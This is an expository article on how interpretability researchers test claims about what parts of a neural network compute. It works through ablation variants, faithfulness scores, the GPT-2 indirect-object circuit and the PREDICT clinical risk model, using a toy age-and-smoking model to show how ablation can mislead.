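# Testing What Part of a Neural Network Does: Ablation, Weight Perturbation, Sampling, Decision Boundaries and Sensitivity Analysis

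## The claim that part of a model does something

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a large body of examples. The finished network can work well even if the people who built it can't explain how. Interpretability research tries to explain how networks work, often by making claims about what their parts do. For example, one claim is that certain units detect curves in images, and another is that a pair of components finds the earlier occurrence of a word and copies what came after it.

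Researchers test such claims by experimenting on the model. They can disable the part and record what changes (ablation), or alter its parameters by controlled amounts (weight perturbation). They can also feed the part many inputs and fit a simple function to its outputs (input-output sampling). Decision boundary analysis locates the inputs at which the model's answer changes, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of the output's variation a part or an input accounts for. These experiments test different kinds of claims, so researchers need to know exactly what a claim means before choosing one.

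### Models as graphs

A small invented model makes the vocabulary concrete. It takes a person's age, *a*, and smoking status, *s*, which is 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. It computes a score,

z = 0.1·ReLU(a − 50) + 0.1·ReLU(50 − a) + s − 1.5,

and flags the person as high risk when z is above 0. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The people who go through the model have ages spread evenly between 30 and 70, and at every age half of them smoke.

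The formula can also be drawn as a diagram. Two input nodes hold a and s. The age goes to two ReLU nodes, their outputs go with s to a node that adds them, and a last node compares the total with zero. This diagram is a computational graph. Its nodes are operations, and its directed edges carry values from one node to the next. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) takes the idea from automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute gradients. The paper requires only that no path through the graph loops back on itself, and it allows any function inside a node. A linear regression then counts as a graph with one edge from each input to the output, and a decision tree counts as a graph whose nodes check thresholds.

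Researchers choose how much of the network to put inside one node. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) call this choice the granularity of a method, which ranges from single neurons (fine) to whole layers (coarse). For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a common choice between the two is the attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

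The graph contains both weights and activations. Weights are part of the model and stay fixed after training. The two 0.1s are weights. The −1.5 is also a parameter, a constant that the model adds for every input. Activations are the values that nodes output on a particular input. For a 30-year-old non-smoker, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs 20, so z is 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the model raises the flag. For a 50-year-old, the weights are the same but both ReLUs output 0.

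A subgraph is any chosen set of nodes and edges, and its complement is everything else. In the small model, the subgraph of interest is the pair of ReLU units and the weights connecting them to the sum. Its complement is the smoking input, the constant and the final comparison.

Language-model researchers usually call a subgraph of this kind a "circuit", but they define the term differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, mean a collection of components that jointly contribute to a behaviour. Cirillo and colleagues require the subgraph to be causally responsible for the behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, go further and describe circuits as the *minimal* subgraphs responsible for a task. Under that last definition, anyone who calls a subgraph a circuit is also claiming that it contains nothing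 unnecessary. It seems safer to use "circuit" for a candidate subgraph and to argue separately for any properties it has.

A claim about a subgraph also needs a task, which is a set of inputs and a score for the model's outputs on them. Barez and colleagues likewise define a behaviour by a set of prompts and a performance measure. The task matters because a part can be essential for one set of inputs and have no effect on another. If everyone in the small model's population were over 50, the second ReLU would always output 0, and deleting it would not change the model's outputs.

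Even a small network has a huge number of subgraphs to choose from. Merry and colleagues count them in a toy network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Its 336 edges have 2³³⁶ subsets, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. Most of them compute nothing anyone could describe. With so many candidates, a search can find some that pass a test by luck, which is one reason to compare a candidate with randomly drawn subgraphs.

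### A hypothesis and its evidence

Merry and colleagues want a standard for explainable models that a regulator could audit, rather than relying on people to recognize such a model on sight. Their basic unit is the annotation, which combines a subgraph, a plain-language hypothesis about what the subgraph does, and evidence that the hypothesis is true of the model. A patient might read only the hypothesis, while a statistician checks the evidence. They don't count a list of the most important inputs as an explanation by itself, because it doesn't describe what the model does with those inputs, but it may serve as evidence for a hypothesis that does.

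Merry and colleagues require a further annotation, with its own hypothesis and evidence, for every junction where parts meet, because annotations of the parts alone do not explain the whole model. For example, if one subgraph computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure, the model might add the two or multiply them.

If a node sends its output both into the subgraph and elsewhere, they split it into two copies in their description, one for each destination. The model itself is unchanged, so an experimenter who silences the real node silences both copies. Separating them requires cutting individual edges.

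Evidence comes in two forms. Analytical evidence is a derivation of the subgraph's behaviour from its formula. Merry and colleagues give the example of a subgraph that computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, hypothesised to produce a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at 50. The slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50, and the second derivative, 2β₁, is positive if β₁ is positive, so the curve has its minimum there. The derivation for the small model is even shorter. At ages of 50 and above, the first ReLU gives a − 50 and the second is zero; below 50, the first is zero and the second gives 50 − a. The subgraph therefore contributes 0.1·|a − 50|, a V with its point at 50, at every age, including ages that nobody has tested.

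Empirical evidence comes from intervening on the model, or running parts of it, and watching what happens. Merry and colleagues list four common approaches:

- ablation, which removes the subgraph or sets it to zero;
- perturbation, which varies its parameters step by step;
- input-output sampling, which records what goes in and comes out and fits an interpretable function to the record;
- substitution, which swaps the subgraph for an interpretable equivalent to check that the description was right.

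Their list has no separate entry for decision boundary analysis, and it includes sensitivity only as what perturbation is meant to characterise.

They acknowledge that this second kind of evidence shows only that a hypothesis is "consistent with" the behaviour the experimenter observed, and that an unusual input might still disprove it. They add that evidence covering the relevant range of inputs is often good enough in practice. That is easy to believe for the small model, since someone could test every whole-number age with both values of s in 82 runs. A language model's possible inputs are all the texts that fit in its context window, so a researcher has to justify their choice of "the relevant range".

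### What the PREDICT case tests

As a demonstration, Merry and colleagues explain a complete model in clinical use. PREDICT estimates a patient's chance of a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within five years. Clinics serving about a third of New Zealand's population use the software. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, derived the equations from the records of 401,752 people, of whom 15,386 had an event. (Warren co-wrote both papers.) Women and men have separate equations. Each equation multiplies twelve predictors and three interaction terms by fixed coefficients, sums the results to get η, and converts η to a risk of 1 − S^exp(η), where S is the five-year survival of a reference patient, 0.983 for women.

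The explanation has 17 annotations: one for each predictor, four for clinically sensible groups of predictors, and one for the whole. All 17 are labelled "Evidence (Analytical)". In most of them, the derivation amounts to reading off a coefficient. The coefficient for age in women is 0.0756, so each extra year multiplies the rate of events by e^0.0756, or about 1.08.

No annotation is supported by an ablation, a perturbation, a sampling run or a substitution. The closest is a note under the age annotation, outside the evidence, which states that removing age cuts the model's R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes it explains, from 0.30 to 0.08. The note gives no procedure. The main text of the original article reports an R² of 30% for women and 29% for men with all predictors included, but no figure for the equations without age. Other numbers in the case study do come from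 data, such as a calibration slope of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement between predicted and observed risk. But these numbers compare the model with patients and don't test what its parts do. Merry and colleagues also make this distinction, since they hold that a model can have a full and valid explanation and still be wrong about the world.

Relying on derivation is reasonable here because the whole formula is public and short, but two of these derivations fail when checked. The smoking annotation puts the extra risk of ex-smokers at 15–25%, but the hazard ratios quoted as its evidence, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, mean 8–9%. The diabetes annotation states that the disease multiplies risk by about 2.0 at age 40 and 1.4 at age 70. The coefficients that Pylypchuk and colleagues published give 2.47 and 1.27 for women, and 2.22 and 1.21 for men. For example, the mean age of women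 in the study was 56.1, so their multiplier at 40 is exp(0.545 + 0.0223 × 16.1). The effect of diabetes does shrink with age, as the annotation states, but faster than its figures imply. Running the equation at those two ages, a small case of input-output sampling, would have revealed the error.

PREDICT demonstrates the scheme on a model that a person can read. It does not test the scheme's empirical half, which large neural networks require because nobody can derive a usable closed formula for most of their parts.

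### Six claims that sound alike

"This subgraph does the job" can mean several things, and authors do not always say which they mean. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of published claims with the methods behind them, and reports that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. In one pattern, authors intervene successfully on some components and then describe the result as the discovery of "the" circuit. The paper attributes the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

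A subgraph is necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the subgraph is left working. Neither property implies the other. If two parts of a model do the same job in parallel, each may be sufficient and neither necessary, while a part that performs one step in a series is necessary but not sufficient. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the two separately for a set of 11 neurons that helps a language model predict the word "eat". When every neuron outside the set was zeroed, the model gave the word 95% of its original probability; when the 11 were zeroed instead, it gave the word 20%. The set is therefore close to sufficient, and most but not all of the prediction depends on it. Barez and colleagues observe that in practice a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient together, and that it typically accounts for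 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

Minimality is the claim that a subgraph contains nothing unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four strengths of this claim. The weakest requires only that the subgraph contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. A stronger version, local minimality, requires that removing any single component break it. A locally minimal subgraph can still contain unnecessary parts, and the paper describes a three-part circuit that fails if any single part is removed but works if two particular parts are removed together. This could happen if one part adds 5 and another subtracts 5, because removing only one changes the answer but removing both does not. The strongest version requires that no smaller subgraph work, whatever components it contains.

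Evidence that a circuit is sufficient does not show that it is minimal. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a particle-physics classifier, tests whether six attention heads are sufficient and states that it does not test whether all six are needed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a set of 189 heads that scored better alone than the intact model did, so the set does not reproduce what the whole model does. The paper acknowledges that, on minimality, its account departs from the picture of a sparse circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes breaking any "minimal circuit" claim into separate checks, among them sufficiency, necessity, performance on fresh data and comparison with null baselines. A toy example passed most of the checks but failed two, because nobody had repeated the analysis from different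 starting points or explored ties in the pruning.

Another type of claim specifies the function that a part computes. "The two ReLU units compute 0.1·|a − 50|" gives an output for every input, whereas "the two ReLU units are necessary" leaves open what they compute. An experimenter can change a model's behaviour by intervening on a part and still be wrong about what the part normally does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of one popular tool for picking out such parts, uses a constructed counterexample to show that an intervention can cause the change even when the interpretation of the undisturbed computation is false.

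Another kind of claim is about where the answer switches, for example that the small model starts flagging smokers at a particular age. This is a claim about the subgraph and its complement together. Changing the constant from −1.5 to −1 would move the switching points without changing the V-shaped curve, and two quite different curves could switch at the same point.

The last claim, about the size of a contribution, needs a number and an explanation of its scale. In the jet-tagger study, one head alone reached 88.6% of the full model's AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a head that contributed nothing would still have reached at least half of the full model's score. A head's measured contribution also depends on which other heads are present. The study added heads one at a time, and the fifth raised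 the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947. The study suggests that this head relays what the earlier four supply. If so, it would have contributed less had it been added first.

### Removing a part, with and without retraining

"Ablation" has two meanings in machine learning. In interpretability, an experimenter disables part of a trained model, leaves the other weights unchanged, and looks at the outputs. In research on training methods, an ablation study trains a new model from scratch with an ingredient left out.

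*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) is a study of the second sort. It gives small networks up to seven mechanisms borrowed from biology and trains them on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. Without any of the mechanisms, the network reached perfect accuracy on unseen cases after 137 passes through the training data. With all seven it took 18 passes, and with two of them removed it took 17, so those two are evidently not needed to learn the task quickly. The comparison does not show what any unit in a finished network does, because each figure comes from a different network.

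Retraining a model after deleting a part of it can compensate for the loss. If someone deletes a ReLU unit from the small model and leaves the other weights unchanged, they can measure the damage. If they then resume training, every remaining weight can change, and the new model may do the same job another way. The R² figure for PREDICT is ambiguous because Merry and colleagues do not state whether anyone re-estimated the other coefficients after dropping age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so re-estimating its coefficient could recover some of the information lost with the age term.

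### A rival with the same averages

Because we know the small model's formula, we can use the model to see which experiments would mislead someone who didn't know the formula. This requires a wrong hypothesis that looks right. The subgraph actually computes 0.1·|a − 50|, so risk is lowest at age 50 and rises in both directions. The wrong hypothesis is that it computes 0.05·(a − 30), which would mean that risk rises steadily with age.

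With ages spread evenly from 30 to 70, the distance |a − 50| is spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the true subgraph's output is spread evenly from 0 to 2. The rival's output is also spread evenly from 0 to 2, because a − 30 is spread evenly from 0 to 40. The outputs of the two functions therefore have the same average, the same variance and the same share above any given level.

The flag rates are also the same whichever function the model contains, at 25% of non-smokers and 75% of smokers. A non-smoker's score is above zero when the output of the age part exceeds 1.5, where the top quarter of its range begins. For a smoker the threshold is 0.5, and three quarters of the range is above it.

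They are different people, though. Both functions give 2 at age 70, but at age 30 the true subgraph gives 2 and the rival gives 0. The real model therefore flags every 30-year-old, whether or not they smoke, while a model built on the rival would flag none.

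## Ablation: removing or isolating a subgraph

In an ablation experiment, the experimenter picks the nodes or edges to disable, chooses values to replace their activations, runs the model on the task's inputs with those replacements, and compares the outputs with the intact model's.

Suppose someone tests the pair of ReLU units in the small model by setting their output to 0. The score becomes z = s − 1.5, which is −0.5 for a smoker and −1.5 for a non-smoker, so the ablated model flags nobody. The intact model flags half the population, so the result is 50% agreement between the two models.

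### Nodes, edges and scores

Disabling a node changes what every later node receives from it, whereas disabling an edge changes what only one later node receives. Each ReLU unit in the small model feeds a single node, so the choice makes no difference there. It matters a lot in a transformer, because each attention head and each MLP (a block that processes every position in the text separately) adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later components take as input. The graph therefore has an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has roughly 32,000 edges by the count in *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automated circuit search.

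Agreement is a crude score because it ignores how strongly the model favours its answer. Language-model researchers often use the logit difference instead. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it turns them into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a named wrong one. A difference of 3.56, for example, makes the correct answer about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Faithfulness is then the share of the logit difference that the subgraph recovers on its own:

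faithfulness = (F_correct − F_wrong) / (M_correct − M_wrong) × 100%

Here M is the intact model's logits and F is the logits after ablating everything outside the subgraph. A score of 100% means the subgraph matches the model. Above 100%, the subgraph favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does, which is also a failure of faithfulness. Below zero, it favours the wrong answer.

A model with every component ablated may still lean slightly towards the correct answer, and the formula above credits the subgraph with that lean. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, subtract it from both halves of the fraction:

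faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this version, m is the average logit difference, C is the subgraph working alone, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the average logit differences for C, M and ∅ were 3, 4 and 1, the first formula would give 75% and the second 67%.

### Choosing the replacement value

A removed activation has to be replaced with another value, because the next node takes a number as input. Zero is an arbitrary choice. In the small model, the age part outputs 1 on average, and the constant of −1.5 only makes sense with a contribution of about that size. Setting the output to 0 deletes the information about age and also lowers scores by 1 on average.

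Mean ablation separates the two effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the small model, fixing the age part at its mean of 1 makes the score s − 0.5, so the model flags every smoker and no non-smoker. It agrees with the intact model on 75% of people, which means that half the damage from zero ablation came from the shift in level.

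Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. Suppose we replace each person's age contribution with that of someone picked at random. The answer then matches the original with probability ¼·¼ + ¾·¾, or 62.5%, for both non-smokers and smokers. Agreement is lower than with mean ablation, even though neither replacement contains information about the person's own age. The borrowed value can be misleading. For example, a 50-year-old non-smoker who borrows a 70-year-old's output gets flagged.

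Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as if it were another. It can also give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training, and they may respond unpredictably. An experimenter assessing a component's importance wants to measure only deletion.

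Li and Janson's remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm. If M_A(x, a) is the model's output on input x with component A fixed at the value a, the optimal constant is

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ],

where L measures the distance between the ablated and the intact output and E averages over the task's inputs. A constant cannot tell the model anything about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and the best constant does at least as well as the average one. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks.

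| Ablation | Replacement | What survives | Agreement in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing from the component | 50% |
| Mean | average over a reference set | whatever is the same across that set | 75% |
| Resample | activation from another input | whatever the two inputs have in common | 62.5% |
| Optimal | the least harmful constant | whatever one constant can convey about the task in general | 75% |

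In the small model, the mean is already optimal, as is any other constant above 0.5 and up to 1.5. The mean was far from optimal in GPT-2 small, where Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time on a task that requires choosing between two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. If their argument is right, spoofing caused most of the loss measured with the older methods for a typical component.

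Many studies avoid some of the spoofing by resampling from a matched input, which differs from the original only in the detail that decides the answer. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation, and they compared its ranking of components with those from other methods. Optimal ablation gave the most similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. However, someone has to design suitable input pairs for every task, and the replacement can leak information about the original input because it still depends on that input.

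### Ablating the subgraph or its complement

Ablating a subgraph tests whether it is necessary, and ablating the rest of the network tests whether it is sufficient. When the age part of the small model is fixed at its mean, agreement is 75%. When the age part is left intact and smoking is fixed at its mean of 0.5, the score is 0.1·|a − 50| − 1, and agreement is again 75%. The age part is therefore neither fully necessary nor fully sufficient, as expected for one of two inputs.

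Matched inputs allow each test to run in two directions. The experimenter first runs the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour, and on a corrupted one, which doesn't. They can then put corrupted activations into the clean run to destroy the behaviour, or put clean activations into the corrupted run to restore it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations and what each should produce if the circuit is right:

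| Input | Activations replaced | Expected result | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | the subgraph's, with corrupted values | the correct answer disappears | necessity |
| Clean | the complement's, with corrupted values | the correct answer survives | sufficiency |
| Corrupted | the subgraph's, with clean values | the correct answer returns | sufficiency |
| Corrupted | the complement's, with clean values | the correct answer stays away | necessity |

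Of the two sufficiency tests, corrupting every edge outside the circuit during a clean run is stricter, because information about the clean input can then reach the output only through the circuit. When a clean activation is patched into a corrupted run, it can also travel onward along edges outside the circuit.

The choice of input pair also limits the conclusion. Suppose the clean input is a 30-year-old non-smoker and the corrupted input is a 50-year-old non-smoker. Moving the age part's output of 2 from the first run into the second raises z from −1.5 to 0.5 and restores the flag. The age part passes the test perfectly, but only because the two people differ only in age.

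Published descriptions sometimes conflate necessity and sufficiency. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) presents its faithfulness measure as a test of whether a set of neurons is necessary and sufficient for arithmetic, but the measure ablates only neurons outside the set, which bears on sufficiency rather than necessity. It also leaves all the attention heads and the first 16 layers' MLPs intact, while the baseline it subtracts comes from a model with every head and MLP neuron ablated. Some of the recovered performance may therefore come from the heads and early MLPs.

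### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, is the best-known ablation study of a language model. It explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed the ball to". The correct next word is "Anna", the indirect object, and the natural mistake is "Tom", the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

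Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their means because they found that zeros gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "Anna", "Tom" and "Lucy". This average keeps the information that a name should come next, but loses which name it is and that one name appeared twice. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information about repetition, because every one of them repeats a name.

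To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on an original sentence but replaced one head's activation with its activation on the three-name version, only along chosen paths, such as the direct path from that head to the logits. A large fall in the logit difference marked the path as important. This identified three important heads near the end of the network, called "Name Mover" heads, which attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate check of what each head writes, the name it had read was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

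The next round of patching found four heads that steer the Name Movers' attention away from the subject. A third round found the heads that detect when the subject's name has already occurred and pass this information to those four. The circuit thus lists the names, drops the one that appears twice and outputs the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the backup heads, takes over the copying only when the regular Name Movers are disabled.

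With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Because a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and several others, was about as faithful, Wang and colleagues added a completeness test. They removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M and checked whether the two still performed alike, meaning that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, where F is the average logit difference. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst-case set one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference.

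They also showed that every head in the circuit matters in at least one situation. For each head, there is a set of other heads such that removing the head along with the set, rather than the set alone, changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is much weaker than showing that no smaller circuit would work. The simpler circuit's score suggests that a smaller one does work if faithfulness is the only requirement.

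### How the scores change with the method

Miller and colleagues re-tested this circuit and two others to find out how far the scores depend on the details of the ablation. They identify six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- the granularity of the graph (layers, heads, neurons or something finer);
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
- the replacement value;
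- whether to ablate at every token position or only at the positions the hypothesis leaves out;
- whether to destroy a clean signal or restore one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves intact many connections that the hypothesis excludes. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit as specified favoured the right name more than GPT-2 does. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of means also lowered it, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.

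The score also depended on smaller details. It rose steadily with the number of sentences that went into the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. It was higher for sentences with the names in one order than in the other. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, and averaging the ratios for individual prompts instead gave a substantially higher score. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%.

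Individual prompts also varied widely around the 87% average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

Their second case was a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. Its discoverers had resampled nodes. When Miller and colleagues tested its edges, the circuit scored much better with means than with resampling, so a different choice of method would have left the discoverers either more or less confident in the same circuit. The third case was a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Resampling reduced its accuracy to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the corrupted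 prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so inserted a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which was trying to locate where the model recalls facts rather than find a complete circuit.

To test whether one type of ablation is correct, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler rather than from training, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the edge. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation and then tested search algorithms that used resampling,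 so the algorithms appeared to recover the circuit imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and applied all three algorithms to edges, each recovered the true circuit perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a task by itself, because the ablation determines part of what the circuit has to do. With zero ablation, a circuit for the indirect-object task has to include whatever makes the model predict a name next. With means from the three-name sentences, the replacement values already supply that information, and the circuit only has to choose the name. The replacement value therefore depends on which of these two tasks the researcher means. Some other choices do have a right answer; for example, an experimenter should test a circuit specified by edges by ablating edges.

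The re-test casts more doubt on the 87% figure than on the account of the heads. The evidence that Name Movers copy names comes from what they attend to and what they write, and none of the six choices affects either. Li and Janson's results also support the hand-built circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they could find with the same number of edges had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other methods, their search found circuits with fewer edges and losses 84–85% lower. They take this as a sign that the other methods penalize a good circuit for spoofing, but this inference depends on the hand-built circuit being nearly right.

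An ablation can itself lead a circuit to the right answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences in which both names appear twice, so that dropping the repeated name should leave no name to output. GPT-2's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's only fell from 3.12 to 2.72, for a faithfulness of 1.285. With the indirect object mentioned three times, faithfulness reached 2.586. This happened because the circuit's duplicate-detecting heads receive input from only one position, the second mention of the subject. The other positions were ablated because they had mattered little in the original sentences. The heads can therefore detect only the subject, which is always the wrong answer, and the circuit suppresses it. In the intact model, the repeated indirect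 object competes for the same heads' attention.

### Ablation in circuit studies of 2026

Circuit researchers still haven't settled on one method. Arora and colleagues mean-ablate the circuit's complement, and report near-perfect faithfulness for subject-verb agreement circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They also report completeness, the same normalised fraction as faithfulness but with the circuit ablated instead of its complement. This score tests whether the circuit is necessary, and should be close to 0 if it is. Wang and colleagues use the same name for a different test, a head-by-head comparison.

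Several other papers keep the circuit's edges clean and overwrite all other edges with values from a matched corrupted run. *MechRL* does this and scores the result by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and so covers the model's whole prediction, not just two candidate answers. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a logit or probability difference, with the fully corrupted run as the zero point, and defines a circuit's size as the number of edges it needs to reach a faithfulness target of 85% or more.

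Testing a circuit's nodes can give very different results from testing its edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a repeated sequence. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's nodes, rather than only the edges in the circuit, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that edges extracted using words of a particular frequency helped slightly more with words of that frequency than with others. This advantage appeared under resampling but not under zero or mean ablation, so they attribute it to the method rather than the model.

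The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when the experimenter replaces more of the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, disabled circuits containing a small share of the heads and MLPs in five models, across six tasks. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.97. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead keeps a small set of edges and ablates nearly everything else. Of the circuits that passed its resampling test, one still scored 0.92 under mean ablation, but two others scored 0.00. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the replacement value grows with the number of ablated edges, and states that its circuits are not meant to work with all other activity set to zero.

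Li and Subramani's results show that a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. With their main method of finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling a different task's circuit. Those circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. A researcher who had ablated only one circuit on one task would have seen a large drop in accuracy and might have concluded that the circuit was specific to that task. Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

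Zero ablation is still used, mainly to test removal or as a second check. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it because the practical versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, and it treats a large drop only as evidence of necessity. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, relies on mean ablation and repeats its tests with zeros. Faithfulness varied more with zeros, and in one model, keeping only a comparison group of heads preserved more accuracy than keeping only the circuit, although removing the comparison group did far less damage than removing the circuit. The paper attributes this to redundancy or to silencing heads that interfere.

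A circuit can also match a model's successes without matching its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares circuits with the full model on inputs that the model gets wrong. An indirect-object circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors, and restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised this to 75.1%. Optimal ablation improved the match for some of the Python-documentation circuits but left large gaps on the indirect-object task. This suggests that spoofing is only part of the problem, and that circuits chosen for their success on a task can lack components that matter when the model fails.

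### The rival hypothesis under ablation

A second small model built on the rival hypothesis, 0.05·(a − 30), gives the same results as the real model in these experiments. Zero ablation leaves 50% agreement with the model's own intact version, mean and optimal ablation leave 75%, and resampling leaves 62.5%. Ablating smoking instead leaves 75%. The results match because agreement depends only on how often the age part's output exceeds certain thresholds, and both functions exceed each threshold equally often. The thresholds are 0.5 for smokers, 1.5 for non-smokers and, when smoking is ablated, 1 for everyone.

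The experiments show that the age part contributes, because at least a quarter of people get a different answer whatever constant replaces it. But the results fit a risk that climbs steadily from age 30 just as well as one that falls until 50 and then rises.

An experimenter could learn more from the same runs by looking at individuals. Setting the age part to zero lowers each person's z by exactly what that part had contributed: 2 for a 30-year-old, 0 for a 50-year-old and 2 for a 70-year-old. Plotted against age, these drops trace the V and rule out the rival. But the experimenter is then recording the subgraph's output for each input, and using the ablation only to read it.

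## Where ablation misleads: redundancy and altered inputs

An experimenter can carry out an ablation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. One reason is redundancy. If two parts of a model can each do the same job, removing one changes nothing. Another reason is that the replacement values change the inputs to the remaining parts, which may then behave differently than they do in the intact model.

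### Two copies joined by a maximum

Suppose the small model had two copies of its age part, with outputs u₁ and u₂, and used whichever output was larger:

z = max(u₁, u₂) + s − 1.5.

Both copies compute 0.1·|a − 50|, so this model flags the same people as the original. Setting either u₁ or u₂ to 0 has no effect, because the other is never negative and is still the maximum. Someone who removed one copy at a time would find 100% agreement both times and might conclude that the model ignores age. Setting both to 0 cuts agreement to 50%, as removing the age part did in the original model. The model needs at least one copy to do the age part's job, and either is sufficient.

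Other replacement values hide the redundancy. Fixing u₁ at its mean of 1 keeps the maximum from falling below 1, so the model flags every smoker and agreement drops to 87.5%. Resampling u₁ lowers agreement to 81.25%. Both drops come entirely from the inserted values, since u₂ still supplies all the information about age, but they make u₁ look partly necessary.

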